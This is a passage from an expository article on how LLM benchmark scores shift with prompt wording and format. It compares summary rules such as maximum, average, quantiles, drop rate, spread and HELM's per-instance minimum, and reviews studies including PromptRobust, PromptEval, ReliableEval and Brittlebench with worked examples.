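
A minimum is little help to a company that will write one prompt, test it and build it into a product. The company needs to know how well a model does with a good prompt. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the rule should depend on who needs the number. If $s_i$ is a model's average score on a task with instruction $i$, out of $N$ instructions that all mean the same thing, they define

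$$\text{MaxP}=\max_i s_i,\qquad \text{AvgP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i,\qquad \text{CPS}=\text{MaxP}\times\big(1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP})\big).$$

The maximum, MaxP, is for developers who are building one application. The average, AvgP, is for companies presenting a new model, because it shows how well the model performs when instructions are reworded. The combined performance score, CPS, is for someone choosing a model for many tasks, such as a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. CPS is high when the best instruction works well and a typical one works nearly as well.

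To test these rules, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand. This left about 240 instructions per task in LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 in BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They then ran up to 16 open models on 100 items with each instruction.

For the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three under the average or the maximum. On one rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%. On a BIG-bench Hard task, T0++ fell from first to ninth when the instruction changed. A smaller test of OpenAI's models included text-davinci-002, HELM's most accurate model in 2022. Replacing a comma with a colon raised its score on a rhyming question from 8% to 85%.

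These rules are also much less sensitive to faulty rewrites than a minimum over 200 rewrites would be. About 10% of the automatic rewrites for LMentry and 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard were faulty, but leaving them in hardly changed the rankings under any of the three rules, except on one LMentry task.

However, a model's combined score can fall when the model improves. A model that averages 20% over 200 instructions and reaches 60% with its best one has a combined score of $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. If it improves to 90% on that one instruction and stays the same on the others, its combined score falls to about 0.27, because the wider gap between its best and average results lowers the score more than the better result raises it.

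### The range from worst to best

A low minimum can mean that a model is weak or that it is unstable. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, recommend reporting both ends of the range. Their tool, FormatSpread, estimates

$$\text{spread}=\max_i s_i-\min_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is now the model's accuracy with prompt format $i$. The formats differ only in details such as colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters in labels and the numbering of options. The wording stays the same, so there is little doubt that the meaning does too.

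Running every format on every question would take too many queries, so FormatSpread searches for only the best and worst formats. It uses half its queries on each search, at each step favoring the formats that look most promising from the results so far. For a test with 2,500 questions and 320 formats, it can estimate the spread to within two points using 5% of the possible queries.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 tasks with only ten random formats each. The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and several tasks had spreads above 70. On a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity to format. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

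Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models (13B and 70B) led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with another format. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a significant lead with one format did not guarantee a lead with another.

The spread separates instability from weakness, but it doesn't measure how good the model is. A model that gets everything wrong with every format has a spread of zero. Like the minimum, the spread also depends on the number of versions tested, since more versions can lower the worst score and raise the best. Sclar and colleagues expect the spread to grow by at least five points on about 17% of tasks when a tester goes from ten formats to 20. Two models' spreads are therefore comparable only if the tester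 used the same number of formats and searched equally hard.

Critics of the minimum accept that a single format is enough for a developer who has found one that works. The range matters more when researchers compare models, or when a model's users might choose a bad format without knowing it.

### The share of the score lost

HELM's score combines accuracy with consistency, so a strong model can lose many points and still rank first. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, isolate the loss by dividing it by the original score. Their performance drop rate is

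$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{total score with the altered prompt}}{\text{total score with the original prompt}}.$$

They chose a ratio because their 13 datasets use different measures, including accuracy for classification and word overlap for translation. Models also start from very different levels, so a ten-point loss means something different at 95% than at 20%.

Dividing by the original score can reverse HELM's ranking, as two invented models show.

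| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Right both times (HELM's rule) | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 72% | 72% | 20% |
| Y | 60% | 57% | 57% | 5% |

X scores 15 points higher under HELM's rule, but Y has the lower drop rate. X is the better choice for anyone who wants correct answers, because it is more accurate even if every prompt is altered. The drop rate is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method has made a model less sensitive to wording.

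PromptRobust alters the instruction and leaves the question unchanged. Most of its alterations come from programs that search for changes that hurt a particular model's performance, so the drop rate measures the damage from deliberately harmful prompts. Replacing words with similar ones did the most harm, with average drops of 31% and 33% for the two methods tested. Typos lowered performance by 17% and 21%, and adding irrelevant text lowered it by 11% and 12%.

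Vicuna lost 69% on average, Llama 2 (13B) 51%, ChatGPT 18%, and GPT-4 and Google's UL2 8% each. GPT-4's result is not comparable with the others because searching for prompts that hurt it would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues reused the ones they had built against ChatGPT. They found that prompts built against one model usually do much less damage to others.

A drop rate can also make a model look more robust than it is if the model was hardly better than chance to begin with. On a yes-or-no task, where guessing scores 50%, a model that falls from 95% to 50% loses 47% of its score, while one that falls from 55% to 50% loses only 9%. Subtracting the score for guessing from the scores before and after the drop would fix this, since both models would then lose 100%.

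Ratios are unstable when the original score is small. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna prompts built to fool T5-large by swapping words, Vicuna's average drop rate was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 percentage points. On this measure, the prompts more than doubled its score, probably because a few of its original scores were close to zero and small gains on them became very large percentages.

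### A low quantile instead of the lowest score

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the whole distribution of a model's scores over many prompt templates, from which readers can choose a quantile. A quantile stabilizes as the tester adds prompts, whereas the minimum can keep falling. The median is the model's typical performance, and the 95% quantile is roughly what an expert at writing prompts could achieve. The 5% quantile describes the low end for a user without that expertise.

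Suppose a model's scores over templates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of four points. The expected minimum falls from about 64% with ten templates to 60% with 100 and 57% with 1,000. The 5% quantile is 63.4% regardless of the number of templates, and adding more only makes the estimate more precise.

The obstacle is cost. An average MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 100 templates would require about 25,000 queries per model. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues developed, runs a small fraction of them and predicts the rest. It comes from the statistics of school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered different questions. Here the templates play the part of the pupils. The simplest version gives each template $i$ a quality $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, and assumes that

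$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

A template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer to a question with difficulty 0, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2.

The method "borrows strength" across templates and questions by using results from other templates to estimate how hard each question is. This makes a few answers from any one template much more informative. Suppose a tester has tried template 1 only on hard questions, with 50% correct, and template 2 only on easy ones, with 70% correct. Template 2 has the higher simple average. But if the model answered only 30% of the hard questions and 90% of the easy ones correctly with the other templates, template 1 is probably better.

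After fitting the qualities and difficulties, PromptEval estimates each template's score over all $J$ questions by adding the real results to the predicted ones:

$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{J}\Big[\sum_{j\ \text{tested}}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\ \text{untested}}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta_i-\hat\beta_j)}}\Big],$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sorting these estimates gives the quantiles. Better versions also use features of the template's text, so that results from one template help to predict the score of a similar one. The sampling is balanced, with roughly equal numbers of queries for each template and each question.

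Maia Polo and colleagues checked the method against full results for 15 open models and 100 templates on MMLU, and against existing data from BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. On MMLU, it could estimate the quantiles accurately with about as many queries as testing two templates in full. The median often needed only 200 queries. Extreme quantiles needed more, including the 5% quantile that could replace the minimum.

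In the full MMLU results, scores averaged over all 57 subjects varied fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, though, a model's best and worst templates were typically about ten points apart. A company that needs a model for one subject, such as law, therefore has more reason to look at the low quantile than someone comparing models on overall knowledge.

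Using a quantile means accepting that some prompts will do worse. If users were spread evenly over the templates, about one in 20 would have a template that scores at or below the 5% quantile, and the quantile doesn't show how far below it the worst fall. PromptEval's formula also assumes that a better template is better for every question, but real templates may help with some questions and hurt with others. These effects can cancel out in a template's average, but they strongly affect HELM's per-instance minimum, so PromptEval is a poor way to estimate HELM's score with little compute.

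### How many prompts are enough?

Rules for summarizing many prompts leave open how many prompts to test. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, treat the prompts as a random sample from all the acceptable ways to present a test, and report the mean and variance of the model's scores. They call an evaluation with $n$ prompts reliable if

$$P\big(\lvert\mu_{\text{sample}}-\mu_{\text{all}}\rvert>\varepsilon\big)<\delta,$$

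where $\mu$ is the mean or the variance, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of exceeding it. They suggest an error of one percentage point and a risk of 10%.

Since nobody can run all the prompts, the critics first test a fairly cheap reference model on 100 of them. They then compare the results from smaller subsets with the result from all 100, and choose the smallest subset size whose error stays within $\varepsilon$ in 95% of cases. The other models are tested on only that many prompts. A tester who can't afford that many can use fewer and report a larger margin of error.

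They applied this to five models, varying the instructions, the order and labels of the options, and the separators between them. The table gives their results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. I calculated the last column from the published variances with the usual normal approximation, for an error of at most one point in 90% of cases.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation over prompts | Prompts needed (approximate) |
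|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 47% | 1.7 points | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 2.0 points | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 3.0 points | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 38% | 3.2 points | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 7.1 points | 138 |

A number of prompts that is plenty for Grok-3 is far too few for DeepSeek-V3, so basing the number on a single reference model can mislead testers. Testing only one prompt is also risky. If a tester picked one random prompt for GPT-4o and another for Claude, GPT-4o would score higher about three times in ten, despite its lower mean.

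The suggested error margin of 0.01 is too large for the variance, which needs a much smaller margin of its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest variance in the table is 0.0051, so even a guess of zero would be within the margin. The definition also covers only uncertainty about prompts. With 198 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of about 3.5 points, which adding prompts can't reduce.

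There is no similar method for estimating the minimum over all acceptable prompts. A random sample gives a good estimate of the mean because one unusual prompt hardly affects the mean. But that prompt could determine the minimum, and the sample may not include it.

Later work has adopted the approach. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten rewordings for each of 222 questions. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) applies similar reasoning to variation from chance instead of wording. It repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times under the same conditions and reports the distribution of results.

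### The best case

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, the Stanford study that used DSPy to vary HELM's prompts, argues that a fixed prompt can understate what a model can do. For each model, the researchers compared HELM's standard prompt with four structured ones and highlighted the best result. This gives a rough estimate of the highest score a model can reach, whereas HELM's robustness score estimates the lowest. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks.

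| Model | HELM's prompt | Best of five prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The six models rank in the same order in both columns, although their order changed on five of the seven individual benchmarks. Some of those changes are within the margin of error. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt but trailed by 34.7% to 35.3% with the best prompts. Claude's new lead is too small to be meaningful, but the disappearance of o3 Mini's 13-point lead is a real change. It probably happened because o3 Mini reasons step by step by default, while Claude did so only when instructed to.

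Asking for reasoning also made scores less sensitive to the rest of the prompt. On the same benchmark, the standard deviation of Qwen3's scores over three prompts fell from 3.5 points without reasoning to 1.0 with it, and GPT-4o's fell from 1.0 to 0.2. This is weak evidence, with only three prompts in each group, but it suggests that a better prompt can sometimes raise a model's lowest score as well as its highest.

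The ceiling comes from changing the prompt and HELM's floor from changing the question, so they are not the top and bottom of the same range. To find out how low a well-prompted model can score, a tester would have to use the best prompt and misspell the questions.

Luck inflates a maximum score just as it lowers a minimum. If 200 instructions each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best of them would score about 64% on a test of 100 items, assuming luck affected each score independently. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the best-scoring instruction on new items. The bias in the Stanford results should be much smaller because they involve only five prompts and larger tests.

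*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the test conditions, especially when the budget is small. It proposes ranking prompts by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated score minus a margin for uncertainty. If the margin is 1.64 standard errors, a prompt that scores 82% on 50 items has a bound of about 73%. One that scores 80% on 400 items has a bound of about 77%, so it is the safer choice despite its lower score.

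A leaderboard of best-case scores would also reward whoever searched hardest for a good prompt. The Stanford researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest standardizing the kinds of prompt allowed, reporting how much searching went into each result, or summarizing performance over several prompts.

### All the rules on one set of answers

In this invented example, three models answer the same 100 questions with five prompts. Prompt 1 is the benchmark's own.

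| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Questions right with all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 52% | 50% |
| B | 78% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 78% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 69% | 66% | 65% | 63% |

With five prompts, a 5% quantile would equal the minimum, so the next table uses the 25% quantile, which is the second-lowest score. The drop rate is the average over prompts 2 to 5.

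| Rule | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 90% | 79% | 70% | How well does the model do with the best prompt? |
| Average | 80% | 78% | 68% | How well does it do with a random prompt? |
| Combined score | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | Is the best prompt good, and is a typical one close to it? |
| 25% quantile | 84% | 78% | 66% | What score do at least three-quarters of prompts reach? |
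| Per-dataset minimum | 52% | 77% | 65% | How well does it do with the worst prompt? |
| Spread | 38 points | 2 points | 5 points | How much can the choice of prompt change the score? |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 points | 0.6 points | 2.1 points | How far do scores usually fall from the average? |
| Drop rate | 14% | 0% | 4% | What share of the original score do other prompts lose? |
| Per-instance minimum (HELM) | 50% | 45% | 63% | What share of questions does it get right with every prompt? |

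Model A ranks first under the top four rules and suits a developer who can choose the prompt and avoid the fifth one. The quantile leaves out A's bad prompt entirely, while the per-dataset minimum counts only that prompt. Model B ranks first under the next four rules. Its accuracy looks almost perfectly stable, but it gets different questions wrong with each prompt, and it misses 55 of the 100 with at least one prompt. Only HELM's rule reflects this, and only that rule ranks C first. C is the least accurate model with four of the five prompts, but it would suit a service that must answer the same question correctly for every customer, however they word it.

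All the figures come from the same 1,500 answers, so a benchmark that has already tested several prompts can report every rule without running more queries. The first eight rows require only the accuracy for each prompt, but HELM's rule requires the results for each question.

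## Do current models still fail on altered inputs?

Models from 2025 still scored several points lower when researchers added typos or stray spaces to questions, though clean paraphrases lowered most models' scores very little. Some of this drop probably came from software that rejected answers in an unexpected format, and some from alterations much harsher than HELM's. The strongest models of late 2026 still answer easy questions inconsistently, but the main evidence for this comes from a test that changes the questions as well as their wording.

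### What Brittlebench changes

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered eight existing benchmarks and carried out more than 1,800 runs. The team, based mostly at Meta, first posted the paper in March 2026 and revised it in October. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). In the other two, models write code (HumanEval) and solve school math problems (GSM8K). The main models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

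| Family of alterations | What changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, or missing short words such as "of" |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory rewording |
| Paraphrase | GPT-4o rewrites the question with new words, a new sentence structure or no set rule |

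The main results come from applying one alteration at a time, whereas HELM combined four. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, compared with at most 10% in HELM. The rule for extra spaces can insert up to ten in a row.

Romanou and colleagues count an alteration as preserving the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes and flagged five, or 0.2%, as failing this standard. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

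This check is weaker than it looks. GPT-5 almost never reported a failure, so nearly all the disagreements must be questions that the experts thought were damaged. The experts therefore judged close to 6% of the questions damaged, which could explain a noticeable part of a drop of six to nine points. They also saw the original next to the altered version, which makes a garbled question easier to understand.

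### What the alterations cost

For each family of alterations, Romanou and colleagues report

$$\text{drop}=A_0-\min_j A_j,$$

where $A_0$ is a model's accuracy on the original questions and $A_j$ its accuracy under alteration $j$, both averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. This works like a per-dataset minimum, so HELM's per-instance rule would probably give a score well below the lowest $A_j$.

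The table gives drops in points for prompts without solved examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 81.5% | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 78.5% | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
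| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 66.4% | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 43.5% | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 lost almost as many points to word-level changes as Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. Romanou and colleagues take results like this as evidence that larger models don't outgrow the problem. But Llama's original score was much closer to the 25% or so that guessing would earn on these tests. Llama lost about half of its margin over guessing, while GPT-5 lost 19% and Claude 12%. By that measure the commercial models were considerably more robust. The margins of error are wide, though. Depending on the mix of benchmarks, Claude's word-level drop could plausibly be from 4 to 10 points, and GPT-5's from 4 to 17.

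Claude did worst with runs of extra spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.28 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19. GPT-5 did worst with typos, but it also lost at least 3.5 points on every alteration outside the padding family, including spaces around punctuation. It would be odd for such different changes to lower scores by such similar amounts, so something else those tests had in common may have lowered GPT-5's scores.

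Romanou and colleagues give two possible explanations for the small losses from paraphrases. Models may handle a well-written rewording easily, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them in more standard language. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the originals.

Pairs of alterations did more harm than single ones, lowering Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45%. The table's single-alteration results may therefore understate the effect of a combined recipe like HELM's at the same strength.

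Asking Claude to reason step by step only slightly reduced the average loss on typos, missing short words and extra spaces, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

#### Changes in the rankings

A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Any swap counts, even one between two models with nearly equal scores. The figure excludes the commercial models.

Some alterations changed the rankings much more than others. The correlation between the original and new rankings averaged 0.67 when the prompt was in quotation marks, which is about what you would get if the top model of the six fell to fourth place. It averaged 0.91 when spaces were added around punctuation, which corresponds to one or two swaps between neighboring models. Each model answered each version only once, so the results can't show how often the order would have changed by chance.

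### Wrong answers or unreadable ones?

Some of the largest drops in Brittlebench look like formatting failures. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.9% when the prompt was in quotation marks and 10.7% when the prompt also contained solved examples, which is worse than random guessing. The software accepts an answer only if the model puts its letter inside a special tag, so Llama almost certainly omitted or misused the tag in many replies.

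Claude's results suggest the same. In the experiment on step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues excluded questions for which the software could not find an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude's accuracy on the original questions was 92.0%, compared with 78.6% in the main results. The three alterations lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points, compared with an average of 5.11 in the main results. Unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference, because the reasoning experiment also pools all the questions. This gives the most weight to MMLU, the largest of the six tests, where typos lowered Claude's accuracy by only about two points.

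Hua and colleagues traced much of models' apparent prompt sensitivity to rigid scoring. In an extreme example, Google's Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The scoring software took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. When Gemma instead wrote out a reply and another language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

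That comparison changes both how the model answers and how the software scores it, so rigid scoring may not be the only cause. Using a language-model judge doesn't always make the rankings consistent, either. On GPQA's science questions, the average correlation for the same four models was still only 0.50. A judge also isn't always necessary. On the math benchmark MATH, where the scoring software recognizes equivalent formulas, the two methods gave similar results.

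Hua and colleagues varied the prompt template but not the questions. Their findings therefore apply most directly to Brittlebench's padding and augmentation, and less to typos, which can hide information the model needs.

Code-writing scores fell for a different reason. Models copied the broken words into their programs, so word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%. One program contained `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but can't run. This is a failure for anyone who wants working code, but it is weak evidence of how models handle everyday typing, since few programmers put spaces inside the names in their own code.

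### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

Brittlebench's second measure looks at individual questions. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers version $j$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar Y_i$ be its average over the versions of question $i$. The variance of all these results splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar Y_i)}_{V_{\text{item}}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

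The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong, and the second is large when results change between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the total variance.

Here is an invented example with four questions and two versions.

| Question | Original | Altered | Average | Variance between versions |
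|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the eight answers are correct, so the total variance is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The last column averages 0.125, which is $V_{\text{prompt}}$. The four question averages also have a variance of 0.125, which is $V_{\text{item}}$. The brittleness score is therefore 50%.

The model's accuracy is 50% on both versions, so its drop is zero. Its score under HELM's rule is 25%, because it answers only the first question correctly in both versions. If it answered questions 1 and 2 correctly in both versions and the other two in neither, its accuracy on each version would still be 50%, but its brittleness score would be zero and its score under HELM's rule would be 50%.

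$V_{\text{prompt}}$ and HELM's minimum are closely related. Suppose a tester picks two of a question's $K$ versions at random and gives credit only if the model gets both right. The expected score is

$$\bar A-\frac{K}{K-1}\,V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $\bar A$ is the average accuracy over all versions. In the example, this is $0.5-2\times0.125=0.25$.

Romanou and colleagues report that prompt changes account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A model with an average accuracy of 75% has a total variance of 0.1875. If prompt changes accounted for 25% of that variance across 16 versions of each question (the original and 15 alterations), the model would get two random versions both right about 70% of the time. If they accounted for 50%, it would do so about 65% of the time. HELM's two-version rule would therefore lower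 such a model's score by five to ten points even if every alteration left its average accuracy unchanged.

The brittleness score is hard to compare between models of different accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions correctly in one version of a two-version test and incorrectly in the other. $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.025 for both, but a model with 50% accuracy scores 10% and one with 90% accuracy scores 28%, because the more accurate model has a smaller total variance. Guessing also raises the score. On GPQA, where prompt changes caused more than half of the variance, many of the unstable answers may have been guesses.

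#### How much could be chance?

Brittlebench runs each version once, so Romanou and colleagues can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. They therefore call their prompt component an upper bound on the effect of the alterations.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran identical GSM8K prompts on four configurations of recent small models, with the randomness setting at its minimum. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of results changed, about equally often in each direction. Variation of that size would add only between 0.006 and 0.012 to $V_{\text{prompt}}$, or 3% to 6% of the total variance for a model with 75% accuracy. If Brittlebench's models are equally consistent across reruns, chance explains little of their brittleness.

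Overall accuracy also varies little between runs. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five identical runs of models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash differed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Claude's 0.38-point loss from paraphrases is within that range, while its 6.49-point loss from word-level changes is far above it.

Models' results can be much less stable on harder tasks. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) gave two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, the same fault-diagnosis cases three times. Depending on the method, 32% to 36% of the cases were ones that Luna solved in some runs but not in others. For Sol, the share was only 7% to 8%.

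### When the average hardly moves

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that paraphrasing questions changed average accuracy very little. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite text in five ways: changing prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style more formal, and converting the text to African American English. Automatic filters rejected paraphrases that ignored the instruction, changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

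Nine open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, were tested on eight MMLU subjects and on BBQ, a test of social bias. Gemma 3 12B, the strongest of the nine, fell from 56.7% to 55.5% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 82.0% on BBQ. For all nine models, the average change was at most 2.2% of the original score on MMLU and 1.2% on BBQ.

These figures are weak evidence of robustness. Six of the nine models scored within about two points of 25%, the score expected from guessing, on the original MMLU questions, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. Also, when no paraphrase passed the filters, the researchers kept the original sentence, which made the average change smaller.

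Individual answers did change, but Chataigner and colleagues explain that predictions shifted in both directions, so gains on some questions offset losses on others. Effects also differed between subjects. For Gemma 3 12B, changing the voice lowered accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12% of its original value, while substituting synonyms raised it in econometrics by 5.6%. The algebra result is doubtful because the filters worked badly for changes of voice. In a sample from BBQ, people rejected more than half of the voice changes that the filters accepted.

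Average accuracy can stay fairly stable while many individual answers change, as data from Hua and colleagues show. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, each asked with 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues consider this high agreement, and it supports their point that average accuracy is stable. But the other 27% were answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others, so HELM's rule would give no credit for any of them.

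Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge averaged 90.3% and varied by only half a point between templates. But of the 50 questions in the human check, 14% had mixed results, meaning that the model got them right with some templates and wrong with others. It therefore got at most 86% of the 50 questions right with every template, though this figure is rough because the sample is small. On GPQA, 48% of the questions had mixed results.

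The two sides of this dispute are mostly measuring different things. Average accuracy can be nearly the same under every prompt even when a quarter of the individual results change with the prompt.

### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of reliability on very easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 recent models on 544 text and image questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

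The main score, family pass^4, measures how consistently a model answers across repeated runs and across the variations in a family. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their family scores averaged only 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

Those figures suggest that each family score covers more than four answers. If it covered only one answer per question, a model with 96% accuracy would get all four right in at least 84% of families, because the 4% of answers it got wrong could affect at most 16% of families. The actual score is 80.5%, so the test presumably also requires success in repeated runs of each question.

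The exam applies an all-or-nothing rule like HELM's, and even the strongest models fail some simple tasks under that rule. These results don't show that altered wording causes the failures. A variation with different objects or a different layout is a new question that may differ in difficulty, and the family score also falls when a model's answers vary by chance.

The failure rates also can't be read as typical of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and they looked for failures that people would find surprising. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are better evidence of how models read pictures than of how they handle a badly typed question.
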